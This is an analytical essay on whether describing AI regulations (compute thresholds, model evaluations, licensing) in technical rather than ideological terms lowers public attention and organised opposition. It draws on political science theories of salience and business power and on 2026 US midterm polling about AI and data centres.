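# How the Framing and Public Salience of AI Rules Affect Organised Opposition

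## What do salience, framing and organised opposition mean for AI rules?

Since about 2019, governments in the United States and the European Union have proposed, passed and sometimes withdrawn rules for artificial intelligence. Some oblige companies to report very large training runs or to test their models; others would make companies ask for official permission first. People who want such rules can describe them in terms of computing thresholds, test protocols and standards, or in terms of corporate power, rights and how much government should do. Many choose the technical terms, roughly because they think a rule that looks technical draws less public attention, and so meets less resistance and lasts longer.

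*Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many AI safety advocates write, presents a fairly pure version of the argument. Its author urges advocates to frame AI safety as a technical problem as far as they can, keep it away from existing culture-war topics, and let experts work out standards before politicians take up the subject. The post borrows a model from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. In a "closed policy subsystem", a few agencies, committees and interest groups handle an issue in technocratic terms, and policy changes in small steps. In the "macropolitical arena", parties fight over the issue, and policy changes abruptly. American gun control moved from the first to the second after 1977, when the National Rifle Association turned from hunting and marksmanship to the right to bear arms, and the author fears the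 same for AI safety. The argument is a reasonable hypothesis rather than a finding, since it rests on a handful of historical analogies (the ozone layer, aviation safety, nuclear arms control) and the author disclaims any expertise on politicisation.

The hypothesis is that framing affects how much attention AI rules get, that attention affects how much organised opposition they face, and that opposition affects whether they survive. Any one of these claims could be false even if the other two are true.

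The words supporters choose probably have only a small influence on what the public notices. In a 2024 explainer for Good Authority, a political science site, Alex Kustov and James Dennison call the research on political messaging mixed and give more weight to events and social conditions than to deliberate agenda-setting. If an AI system causes a disaster, the subject will be front-page news even if the statute is written in dry language.

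The link from attention to opposition is ambiguous because "resistance" can mean either party conflict, in which legislators divide along party lines, or organised opposition, in which firms, trade bodies, campaign groups and political funds act together to block, weaken or repeal a rule. Parties have little reason to fight over a bill that voters have never heard of, but the companies it would bind will still read it. In *The Devil You Know*, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues that the technology industry's allies on the American right win most easily on low-salience policy, because winning on a high-salience issue requires a fight or a deal with more influential groups. Political scientists call the general condition quiet politics. If Leicht is right, low public attention could reduce party conflict while helping lobbyists.

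A rule can survive strong opposition, and it can also face no opposition because it requires little or nothing of anyone. Weak rules of this kind tend to stay on the books, which can mislead anyone reading the historical record. If weak rules are also the ones supporters describe in technical language, technical framing will seem to have protected rules that survived because they were weak.

### Salience, opinion and knowledge

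Salience is the weight that the public gives an issue when it judges politicians. The term comes from research on voting, and Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, sets out the model behind it. Each voter *i* holds a position *S* on each issue *j*, and a politician holds a position *Q*. The voter's regard for the politician is then

U_i = a + B Σ_j b_ij |S_ij − Q_j|^x + u_i

*B* is negative, so distance between a voter and a politician lowers the voter's regard for the politician. The exponent *x* lets large distances count more than proportionally, *a* is a constant, and *u* covers everything else that affects the voter's view. The weights *b_ij* add up to 1 for each voter. The salience of an issue is its average weight across all voters.

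In this formula, opinion is *S* and salience is *b*, and either can change without the other. A voter may want strict testing of AI models but give the issue a weight of only 0.01, so a senator who votes against testing loses almost none of that voter's support. A poll that finds a large majority for a rule is therefore weak evidence of whether legislators will lose support by opposing it. Kustov and Dennison give the example of American gun control, where majorities support new measures but small groups who care intensely stop them.

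Knowledge of an issue is also separate from how much people care about it. Robison's *Does Issue Importance Predict Learning about Candidates?* followed a panel of American respondents through 2008 and 2009 and found little evidence that personal importance went with knowledge of the candidates. Work on AI has begun to distinguish these quantities. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy that examined factual knowledge, beliefs about economic effects, demand for policy, and signatures on real online petitions. None of these is the weight *b*, but signing a petition takes a little effort, so it is probably closer to *b* than an opinion on a questionnaire.

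Salience can also change quickly. In March 2014, only 13% of British adults named Europe among their top three concerns for the next general election, according to a YouGov survey cited by Morgan and Ibsen (2021) in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*. A few years later, the country's membership of the EU dominated its politics. Morgan and Ibsen conclude that political actors construct salience and that no policy area is inherently low in salience, though they add that an issue is less likely to become salient the more technical it gets. This gives some support to the link from framing to attention, but their remark is about how technical an issue is, not how technical someone makes it sound.

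### What the common measures capture

No survey measures the weight *b* directly. The oldest substitute is the "most important problem" question, usually worded "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011, *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*). Wlezien objects that the answers mix an issue's importance with how badly things are going. In his account, an issue is a problem to the extent that people are not getting what they want, and respondents name the issue with the highest product of importance and the gap between what they want and what they get.

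Suppose a voter gives the economy a weight of 0.6, AI a weight of 0.2, and everything else the remaining 0.2. The gap between what she wants and what she gets is 1 on the economy, 2 on AI and zero elsewhere. Multiplying each weight by its gap gives the economy a score of 0.6 and AI 0.4, so she names the economy as the bigger problem. Then growth picks up and the economic gap halves. The economy now scores 0.3, so she names AI, although neither her view of AI nor the weight she gives it has changed.

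Real answers behave much like this. Using American data from 1973 to 2000, Wlezien found that mentions of the economy rose when leading economic indicators worsened, and mentions of foreign affairs rose with dislike of Russia. Asking about the most important *issue* instead of the most important problem barely helps. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) found the two sets of answers strikingly similar and wrote that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive".

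Answers also depend on the question's wording and format. Yeager and colleagues found that a new version of the question revealed more concern about global warming and the environment. The standard wording, which asks about "today", may also understate concern about AI, since many of the harms that worry supporters of AI rules lie in the future. Some pollsters let people answer in their own words, as in WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, which draws on 10,492 respondents since 2023. Others offer a list, as in YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US*. Its categories include "Jobs and the economy", so a respondent who fears that AI will take her job could reasonably choose that, and the figures would not show her concern about AI. YouGov also changed how it asks the question in June 2025, which makes trends across that date hard to interpret.

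In exit polls, pollsters usually give people who have just voted a short list of issues and ask which mattered most. These polls come closest to the definition of salience in one respect, because they concern a judgement of politicians that people have actually made. But they miss any issue left off the list, and they take place only on election days, so they cannot show whether attention rose or fell while a bill was passing. Voters may also name whatever their preferred candidate talked about. Kustov and Dennison note that some researchers doubt that stated importance predicts votes very well in any survey.

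News counts tally how often the press covers a subject. *Capturing Curiosity* calls coverage in the New York Times the most commonly used media-based measure of public attention. But a count records the supply of news, and Kustov and Dennison point out that it is hard to tell whether coverage drives public concern or follows it. A crude count of AI articles will also include the many that are about products and share prices.

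Search volume records what people look up. Mellon (2013), in *Where and When Can We Use Google Trends to Measure Issue Salience?*, notes that search data are weekly, while surveys ask most questions only occasionally, and that search data also cover countries where polling is rare. A later test, *Internet search data and issue salience* (2014), compared weekly American searches with Gallup's "most important problem" answers. Searches tracked salience for fuel prices, the economy, immigration and terrorism, but did less well for other issues. The teaching page *Google trends* lists the usual concerns: who is searching, why, and whether a term such as "jobs" includes searches for Steve Jobs. The concern about motive is severe for AI, because most people who search for a chatbot's name presumably want to use it and have no interest in the law that governs it.

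So whether an AI rule seems to have passed "quietly" depends heavily on how researchers measure public attention. The claim is more credible when survey answers, news counts and searches for the rule itself all show that attention stayed low.

### One rule, two presentations

In a definition reproduced in *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, the communication scholar Robert Entman says that to frame something is to pick out certain parts of a situation and make them "more salient" in a text, so as to promote a particular view of the problem, its causes, its morality or its remedy. Entman uses "salient" to mean prominent within a message, not important to voters. The main question about AI rules is whether prominence in a message affects how much weight voters give the issue.

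Suppose a rule requires any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations to have an independent laboratory test it for dangerous biological knowledge and to send the results to a federal office 30 days before release. (A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, and engineers measure training computation by counting these steps.) A supporter who uses technical framing presents the rule as a matter of measurement, engineering or expert judgement. She says that large training runs produce abilities that are hard to predict, and that a standard test makes results comparable, as crash tests do for cars. Another supporter uses ideological framing, presenting the same rule as a matter of contested values, party identity or the proper size of government. He says that a few billionaires should not decide what risks everyone else must run.

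Opponents can do the same while the text of the rule stays identical. One may say that Washington bureaucrats want a veto over American invention. Another may make the technical objection that computation is a poor proxy for danger and that no laboratory has validated the test.

*The Two Faces of Issue Voting* (Carmines and Stimson, 1980) separates "easy" issues, on which voters can respond from the gut, from "hard" ones that demand knowledge and attention. Easy issues are symbolic rather than technical, concern ends more than means, and have been on the political agenda for a long time. AI testing looks hard by that standard. But the paper also grants that every issue has simple and complex facets, and that either may come to dominate. *"Easy Issues" in American Politics* (Cizmar, 2011) uses the gold standard as an example. The choice of metal to back a currency is highly technical, yet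 in 1896 William Jennings Bryan told the Democratic convention that his opponents would "crucify mankind upon a cross of gold", and the dispute helped to realign the parties. Indebted farmers could tell they were struggling without understanding monetary theory. Cizmar concludes that political discourse makes issues easy, but that the power to frame them has limits.

The content of the rule is one of those limits. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, study AI bills in American state legislatures and treat the definition of the problem and the choice of policy tool as separate potential triggers of party division. A bill that creates a powerful new agency invites an argument about the size of government however it is described. Content that sounds technical can also have large political effects. Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, argue that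 the definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act serves mainly to establish jurisdiction. The definition determines which products regulators can act on.

Another limit is that people other than supporters also frame the issue. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) finds that parties across 33 parliaments are already starting to give AI and work very different political meanings. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht expects that once AI becomes highly salient, the popular case against it will become tied to existing divisions, such as economic anxiety or hostility to big technology firms. This is a forecast, but it fits the gold standard case reasonably well.

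### Compute, evaluation and licensing rules

Three kinds of AI rule lend themselves to different framings. A compute rule either applies once training computation reaches a set amount or controls the supply of AI chips. One example would be a duty to notify the government of any training run above 10^26 FLOP. An evaluation rule requires or organises the testing or auditing of models or their developers, for instance by making a company hire an outside auditor every year. A licensing rule forbids training or releasing a model without official permission, such as by keeping a new model off the market until an agency issues a permit.

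Real laws mix these kinds of rule. The invented rule above uses a compute threshold to decide who must carry out an evaluation. It would become a licensing rule if the federal office could refuse the release, and that change would affect its politics far more than describing the rule in different terms. Compute rules should be the easiest to present as technical, because they come with a number, and licensing rules the hardest, because their whole point is to require state permission, but this is only an expectation. These rules also differ in what they demand of companies, so if licensing proposals fail more often than compute rules, the cause may be those demands, with framing playing no part.

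### Four parts of survival

"Lasting longer" also needs defining. A rule survives fully if a government enacts it, it stays in force, it keeps its substance, and somebody enforces it. Repeal, a court judgment or a conflicting higher law can take it out of force. Later start dates, higher thresholds and new exemptions weaken its substance more gradually.

President Biden issued an executive order on AI in 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A commenter on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that even if you call the order general technocracy, only one party supported it.

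Bank regulation is a clearer example of a rule that stayed in force but was weakened. Morgan and Ibsen describe a study by Keller of EU capital requirements, which set how much of their own funding banks must hold against losses. German banks persuaded other businesses and trade unions that the requirements would cut lending to small firms, and the EU loosened them. The banks deliberately made a technical rule *more* salient, whereas the hypothesis expects opponents to need low salience. The EU's AI Act may be on a similar path. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, lawmakers have delayed and slimmed down the Act's key provisions, though the law itself remains in force.

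A rule can also be weak from the start. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht complains that legislators have plenty of "mediocre and easily-dodged policy" to choose from on salient topics such as jobs and child safety. Such a law would count as a success if judged by enactment, and perhaps by whether it stayed in force, but it would do very little.

Enforcement is the hardest part to observe. If Congress passed the hypothetical testing rule, never amended it, and gave the federal office no staff to read the results, the rule would seem successful by every measure except enforcement, the one that affects what companies do. Even when an office has staff, an absence of fines could mean that every company complied or that nobody checked.

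## What does political science predict about quiet and public rule-making?

The best-known theory of public attention and business power implies that avoiding public attention would work against supporters of AI rules. Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, developed it in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, which compares hostile takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. The four countries ended up with very different rules, but in each, the managers of large firms got the rules they preferred. In the book's closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), Culpepper concludes that business power falls as political salience rises.

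### Why business prefers quiet

Voters can follow only a few issues at a time, so they can discipline politicians only on those. On other issues, a party wins no votes by mastering the subject, so its legislators rely on people who already understand it, usually the managers of the firms concerned. *Quiet politics*, a review that quotes the book at length, lists the managers' advantages: they have strong lobbying operations, legislators and reporters defer to their expertise, and they sit on the committees that write the rules.

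One of these was the Peters Committee, which drew up a voluntary code of practice for Dutch companies in 1997. A former chief executive chaired the committee, and trade unions had no seat on it. Companies essentially ignored its forty recommendations. Finance scholars treat the episode as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that managers kept their takeover defences, which was what they wanted most. Developers who help to write AI standards could end up with a code that is similarly harmless to them.

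Once voters care about an issue, politicians can gain by opposing business and journalists have a reason to learn the details, so managers' expertise gives them less of an advantage. Swissair's collapse in 2001 revealed that managers who had plainly failed were highly paid. Swiss campaigners began an initiative against "fat-cat salaries" in 2006, and Morgan and Ibsen report that it won 67.9% support in March 2013 despite business opposition.

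*Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying*, in American Affairs, describes a larger study with a similar result. Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, partly because the issues that unite business are often ones that voters notice. None of this evidence is experimental, and business may lose on salient issues because its position was already unpopular rather than because the public was paying attention.

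Ten years later, in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper maintains that quiet politics is "alive and well" but changes his account of how business uses it. Populist parties attack experts and elites, which makes deference to managers harder to defend, even though those parties also make backroom deals once in power. Business is also more divided, and individual companies such as Google and Amazon now matter more than trade associations. After the financial crisis, once the large British banks knew that structural reform was coming, they stopped defending their common interests and each fought for itself. If frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, want different rules from one another, a government could exploit their differences in the same way.

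Culpepper also gives more weight to structural power, the influence a firm has because an economy depends on its investment. Ireland built its growth around American technology companies, and its governments defended those companies' interests in EU negotiations through decades of political upheaval. This influence needs little lobbying and may persist despite a good deal of publicity. He also doubts that public attention restrains business as well as it once did, because voters who follow different news outlets may not hear about the same issues.

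### Who controls the volume

Morgan and Ibsen describe several ways in which quiet arrangements become public. In Denmark, employers and the leading unions privately negotiated deals on pay and working conditions. Excluded unions and the media then drew attention to the people who would lose out, and union members rejected parts of the deals. Businesses can also draw public attention to an issue, as German banks did over capital requirements. Swiss companies defeated a proposed inheritance tax by warning publicly that investors would leave.

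In a footnote, Culpepper objects that some subjects, including immigration and income tax, are characteristically salient whatever anyone does, though attention to them still rises and falls. If AI comes to resemble immigration, no choice of vocabulary will keep it out of public attention. During the negotiations over Britain's exit from the European Union, politicians and business organisations argued that the withdrawal treaty required complex technical work that nobody could do properly in public. The argument was reasonable, but it failed to draw public attention away from the subject. Technical framing may be better at delaying attention than at ending it, though Brexit is a single, extreme case.

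In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a fight that draws a crowd. The onlookers far outnumber the fighters, so the result depends on whether they join in and which side they take. The side that is losing in private therefore usually wants to bring the crowd in, while the winning side wants to keep it out.

Suppose a committee of 20 senators is considering a rule on model testing. If 12 support it, its supporters should describe it in dull language and hope for an early vote, while developers have reason to buy advertisements about lost jobs. If only 8 support it, the supporters need public attention, and dull language hurts them. On this view, technical framing helps a side that already has the votes, but the other side can usually defeat the tactic by drawing public attention to the rule.

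### Who pays and who gains

James Q. Wilson's *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) describes four types of politics, which depend on whether a policy's costs and benefits fall on small identifiable groups or spread across the population. *Models of Regulation*, DeLong's 1982 review of the book, draws attention to these types. The examples in this table come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a teaching page at Stanford.

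| | Concentrated benefits | Dispersed benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated costs | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing tax loopholes) |
| Dispersed costs | Client politics (river and harbour works) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

Most AI safety rules fall under entrepreneurial politics, because they burden a few companies and benefit nearly everyone a little. The name refers to the political entrepreneur who has to speak for the unorganised beneficiaries.

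An example with invented numbers shows why they have not. A testing rule costs five firms $20 million each and benefits 100 million people by $2 each. The total cost is $100 million and the total benefit $200 million, so the country would be better off with the rule.

Suppose any one firm can spend $2 million on lobbying and reduce the rule's chance of passing by 15 percentage points. That reduction is worth $3 million to the firm (15% of $20 million), so it should lobby even if the other four do nothing. Five firms can also easily agree on a joint campaign.

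A citizen has $2 at stake, which is probably less than the value of the ten minutes she would spend reading the bill. If the rule passes, she gets her $2 whether or not she helped. A campaign group that needs $10 million would have to raise ten cents from every beneficiary, and asking for the money would cost more than that per person. If only one person in a hundred gave, each donor would have to pay $10 for a $2 benefit. American Affairs traces this reasoning to Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action*, which explains why companies promote their interests more easily than scattered groups do.

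Now suppose that supporters present the rule as a check on powerful companies, and 50,000 people write to their senators, mainly out of anger rather than for the $2. If supporters had called the same rule a measurement standard, nobody would have written. The five firms lobby in both cases, because their lawyers read the text and the rule costs them $20 million however it is presented. The quiet presentation therefore loses the 50,000 supporters and doesn't reduce corporate opposition.

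Quiet rule-making may also remove a less obvious protection for the public. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter from Princeton, notes that politicians sometimes look after an unorganised public because they expect it to become angry later. But whether voters punish a politician depends on whether they hold him responsible, and they are unlikely to blame a senator for weakening an obscure testing standard.

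Keeping the rule-making quiet could still help in two situations. First, if publicity would also have prompted 60,000 people to write in protest at government overreach, supporters are better off without either set of letters. Second, the drafters might use the privacy to make a deal with the firms. If they cut the cost to $1 million per firm, a 15-point reduction in the rule's chances is worth only $150,000 to each firm, and a $2 million lobbying campaign no longer makes sense. Opposition then disappears, but each citizen gets ten cents if the benefits shrink in proportion to the cost.

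Wilson's scheme has weaknesses that matter for AI. DeLong reports the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that often nobody knows who will bear the costs or receive the benefits. For example, the benefit of testing AI models depends largely on how likely certain disasters are, and estimates of that differ enormously. The Princeton chapter adds that politics determines who bears the costs, since legislators can exempt some firms and compensate others. It therefore sorts issues by whether each side has organised.

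Wilson also found that trivial details can make enemies of people who would otherwise ignore an agency. The US workplace safety regulator got into more trouble for requiring split toilet seats, and for a booklet warning farmers about slipping on manure, than for any of its important decisions. The Environmental Protection Agency would not seriously consider charging firms for the pollution they discharged, because it feared being accused of "selling licenses to pollute". Economists regard such charges as a technical instrument, but opponents could use that phrase to turn them into a moral question.

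### Placing the three kinds of AI rule

The political scientist William Gormley sorted regulatory issues by salience and complexity, and described four common patterns. In board room politics, an issue is complex and few voters care, so officials and firms settle it between them. In operating room politics, the issue is just as complex but the public is watching, so politicians demand results from experts. Hearing room politics covers issues that are salient and simple enough for citizens' groups and legislators to argue about directly. Street-level politics covers simple issues of little public interest, which inspectors settle with the businesses they visit.

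Neither Wilson nor Gormley was writing about AI, so the placements below are inferences.

| Rule | Wilson | Gormley |
|---|---|---|
| Compute rule: reporting large training runs | Entrepreneurial: a few developers pay | Board room |
| Compute rule: restricting chip exports | Entrepreneurial: chip makers lose sales | Board room, or operating room when relations with China are in the news |
| Evaluation rule | Entrepreneurial at first, closer to interest-group politics once auditors profit from it | Board room |
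| Licensing rule | Entrepreneurial if it mainly binds the largest developers, client if it mainly keeps out newcomers | Operating room or hearing room |

Licensing is the hardest to classify. A permit system imposes costs and delays on the largest developers, but it may also protect them from competitors who cannot afford to apply. The companies that would lose most may not exist yet, so they cannot lobby against it. Large developers could then be the organised beneficiaries, which is one route to regulatory capture, where the industry steers the rule to its own advantage. In Gormley's scheme, deciding whether a model deserves a permit is complex, but anyone can answer whether companies should need permission at all. Opponents of licensing can therefore easily move the argument into the hearing room by focusing on the second question.

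Gormley's grid also suggests that technical framing might matter most after a rule has drawn public attention, a possibility the usual argument overlooks. Supporters who stress measurement mostly emphasise a rule's complexity and have much less influence over its salience. If an accident later puts AI on the front pages, a rule that people already regard as a job for engineers may end up in the operating room, where expert judgement still carries some weight, while a rule known as a fight over corporate power would more likely go to the hearing room. The grid is consistent with this reading but does not establish it.

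### When prominence itself divides the parties

The strongest support for keeping rules quiet comes from research on Congress. In *Beyond Ideology* (2009), Frances Lee argues that the two parties compete as rival teams as well as disagreeing over principles. A president who passes a popular bill makes his party look competent, so the other party has a reason to vote against it even if it doesn't object to the contents. Lee found that the parties divided more sharply in Senate votes between 1981 and 2004 when the president had put the issue on his agenda, even on subjects such as space and science policy that have no obvious left-right divide.

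Presidents may pick subjects that were about to divide the parties anyway. Lee compared votes on similar subjects, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If she is right, even a technical AI bill could split the Senate along party lines because the president announced it, and advocates would be better off turning down a president's offer to champion it.

Culpepper and Lee mostly discuss different kinds of attention. His theory concerns voters, and hers concerns presidents and party leaders. A president can claim an AI rule as his own without most voters hearing of it. That would disadvantage the rule's supporters under both theories, because parties would have a motive to fight and companies would face little public pressure. The opposite combination, in which voters care but no party leader claims the issue, looks better for supporters of AI rules, but it is probably hard to maintain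 because politicians tend to notice what voters care about.

### How often anyone changes the frame

All these theories leave open whether advocates can choose how people see a rule. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) provide the best available estimate of how often established frames change. They randomly sampled 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on between 1999 and 2002, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and returned later to see whether the frames had changed.

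The framing had shifted on 4 of the 98 issues, and a new frame took over completely on only one, a tax on telephone bills dating from the Spanish-American War. Phone companies wanted to abolish the tax, but a weakening economy, rather than rhetoric, turned the discussion to the government's need for revenue. In the other three cases, a new argument joined the old ones. For example, traditional shops began to argue that exempting online purchases from sales tax was unfair to them.

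Baumgartner and colleagues give several reasons for this stability. The median issue had 19 prominent advocates, and anyone who proposed a new frame could expect opponents to answer it. Organisations had hired staff and gathered evidence for their existing arguments, and their coalition partners had agreed on a common message. Reporters also distrusted new frames from people with something to gain.

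The 4% figure applies only to *re*framing. Most of the issues already had a settled definition by the time of the interviews, and the study could not observe how they had acquired it. *Washington* (Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an earlier paper from the same project, concludes that initial frames tend to be stable. This could encourage supporters of AI rules, since whoever defines a new subject first may keep the advantage for years. But in the study's best-known example of reframing, opponents of a procedure that doctors call "intact dilation and extraction" successfully replaced that technical name with "partial birth abortion".

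Another finding casts more doubt on the whole hypothesis. Many of the sampled issues were visible only to specialists, and lobbyists for obscure causes would have welcomed any coverage. American policy-making normally gets little attention, so if an AI reporting rule passes unnoticed, its supporters' careful wording may have played no part.

The study also suggests that the five firms in the worked example may not win, though they have good reason to lobby. As American Affairs reports, Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no relationship between money and policy change. One of the best predictors of success was whether a side was defending existing policy. This favours the developers before the rule is enacted and the rule's supporters afterwards, whatever language those supporters used to get it passed.

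### What makes a reform last

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows American reforms after enactment. Its cases resemble Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, in which a policy benefits the broad public but burdens well-organised groups. Such reforms often pass when public attention is unusually high. That attention then fades, while the groups that lost keep their offices in Washington and wait for a chance to recover what they gave up.

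The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. Congress kept the power to grant new breaks, the same interests kept asking for them, and over the following years Congress reversed much of the reform. Airline deregulation, which Congress passed in 1978, was more durable. The government closed the agency that had set fares and routes, new airlines entered the market, and the older ones rebuilt their networks around the new system. Within a decade, few companies had anything to gain from a return to regulation.

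For Patashnik, a reform lasts when it dismantles the institutions its opponents would use to reverse it, or when it leads people to make investments that they would lose if it were reversed. Framing plays a small part in this account. An evaluation rule that creates a profession of AI auditors gives several thousand people a reason to defend it, while a reporting rule that sends spreadsheets to an understaffed office gives nobody a reason to, however well its supporters describe it. Because Patashnik selected his cases, they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it operates.

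### The rival predictions

These theories imply different outcomes for AI rules, and the cases provide at least a partial test of each.

- If technical framing works as its advocates hope, rules described as matters of measurement should attract less lobbying than rules of similar cost described as matters of power or rights.
- Wilson's scheme implies that the description should make little difference to the firms. Lobbying should follow the size of the bill and the number of companies that pay it, and it should fall when legislators cut the cost, even if the rhetoric stays as fierce as before.
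- On Culpepper's account, developers should do best on rules that voters ignore. Their victories would often be invisible in a list of enacted laws, because they would take the form of higher thresholds, voluntary codes and generous exemptions. A series of demanding rules that passed quietly over the industry's united objections would count heavily against him.
- Lee's work implies that a bill should divide the parties more after a president or party leader adopts it, with no change in its text and perhaps with no change in public attention.
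- Schattschneider would expect quiet to last only until one side starts losing. The first loud campaign against a technical rule should come from people who have just failed to stop or soften it in private.
- If Patashnik is right, the rules still in force and enforced several years later should be those that created auditors, compliance staff or agencies with a stake in them, whether or not their supporters used technical language.

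The first two predictions are the hardest to tell apart, because the rules that sound most technical are often the cheapest to obey. Separating them requires either two rules that cost about the same to obey but were presented to the public very differently, or one bill whose compliance cost changed while its supporters kept describing it the same way.

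## How much attention do AI rules get, and does wording change support for them?

Most of these predictions depend on how much voters care about AI, and some depend on whether wording can change what people think of a rule. By the US midterm elections of November 2026, AI had become a campaign issue. Most voters expected it to do harm, and many said that data centres had affected their vote, but there is little sign that they were paying attention to any particular AI rule.

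### AI in the midterm exit polls

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI will harm society more than help it, according to a syndicated election report in NDTV Profit. The figure measures voters' opinion of AI but doesn't show how salient the issue was to them.

NBC also asked voters to pick the country's most important problem from a list of six that did not include AI. *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), a summary of the poll in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports that 39% chose the economy, 33% the state of democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime. CNN's figures, reported in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), differ only on democracy, by one point.

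NBC and CNN were probably reporting the same interviews, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. In The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*, Reuters explains that the polling firm SSRS ran exit polls for a consortium of television networks and the Associated Press. SSRS (2025) lists NBC and CNN among six news organisations that used its poll the year before.

The list of issues left out AI, so the result doesn't show that nobody cared about it. Only 4% chose foreign policy, despite the war with Iran, because most people's first answer was the economy or democracy. AI would probably have had a small share too, but that is a guess.

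The issue looks much bigger when voters are asked a different question. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. For comparison, Reuters reported that nearly nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor.

The format of the questions could explain most of this difference. In Wlezien's model, the weights a voter gives to issues add up to 1. For example, a voter might give prices a weight of 0.5, democracy 0.3, data centres 0.15 and everything else 0.05. She would name prices if asked for the single most important problem, but may well call all three issues major factors if asked about each one separately. If every voter answered this way, data centres would score 0% on the first question and 100% on the second, and neither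 number would be close to their weight of 0.15.

CBS News also found that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. Most self-identified Republicans opposed one too, but they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. They may have given the issue little weight, or their Republican candidate may also have opposed the data centre, in which case the issue could not have changed their vote however much they cared.

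### Opinion was fairly steady

The growth of salience since 2023 is hard to trace, because polls that leave AI off their list of problems cannot measure rising concern about it. Opinion is easier to follow and seems to have changed less during 2026 than one might expect from the campaign.

In an NBC News (2026) poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between 27 February and 3 March, 57% said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% said the opposite (Newsmax's *Poll*, 2026). In April, 54% of registered voters had an unfavourable opinion of AI, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 56% of likely voters were more concerned than excited about AI. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it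 good (Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*, 2026).

These pollsters asked different groups different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the negative share stayed between 54% and 57% from March to October. In November 2025, a year before the ABC poll, only 37% of registered voters called AI good for society, according to Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*, so AI's reputation shows no clear sign of collapse either. NDTV Profit says Americans' concerns "compounded" over the year amid a backlash against data centres and a series of AI-enabled hacks. The exit poll's two-thirds is higher than the earlier figures, but midterm voters differ from the general public, and its question was about harm to society rather than risks or favourability.

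The best repeated measure concerns AI rules rather than AI in general. The Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, asked about the same proposals in March 2024 and the summer of 2025. Its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 79% supported a government test of AI that makes important decisions about people, such as whether they get a loan, compared with 81% in 2024. Support for government audits of such systems was 78%, compared with 77% in 2024.

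The public already favored AI rules by large margins in 2024, well before the midterm campaign. If AI mattered more in elections by late 2026, it was probably not because people had changed their minds about what they wanted from the law, although the Maryland series ends more than a year before the election.

Neither party had a clear advantage on AI early in the year. In the NBC poll, 20% of voters said Republicans would handle it better and 19% said Democrats, while 33% said neither party was doing a good job and 24% said they were about the same. Fox's voters split 51% for Democrats and 46% for Republicans. Voters look much more partisan in the Fox poll, presumably only because its interviewers didn't offer a neutral answer, which more than half of NBC's respondents chose.

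By November, Democrats may have gained an advantage on data centres specifically. Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, said a Hart Research exit poll put them 21 points ahead on the issue among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). The figure needs some caution because the group has an interest in persuading candidates that the issue wins votes, but it is consistent with the CBS finding.

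### Data centres get attention that rules do not

A data centre is a large building that uses a lot of electricity, and people can object to it without knowing anything about AI models. In the October poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres in the United States, and even more opposed building them in their own communities. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict data centre development. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centres central to their campaigns.

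Some of this concern carries over to AI as a whole. CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose a local data centre, while those who think it will help society are more open to one. But its polling earlier in the year found that scepticism about data centres came from their effects on the environment and resources. A law requiring developers to test their models for dangerous biological knowledge would not affect a town's water supply, so its supporters cannot assume that angry residents support it or know it exists.

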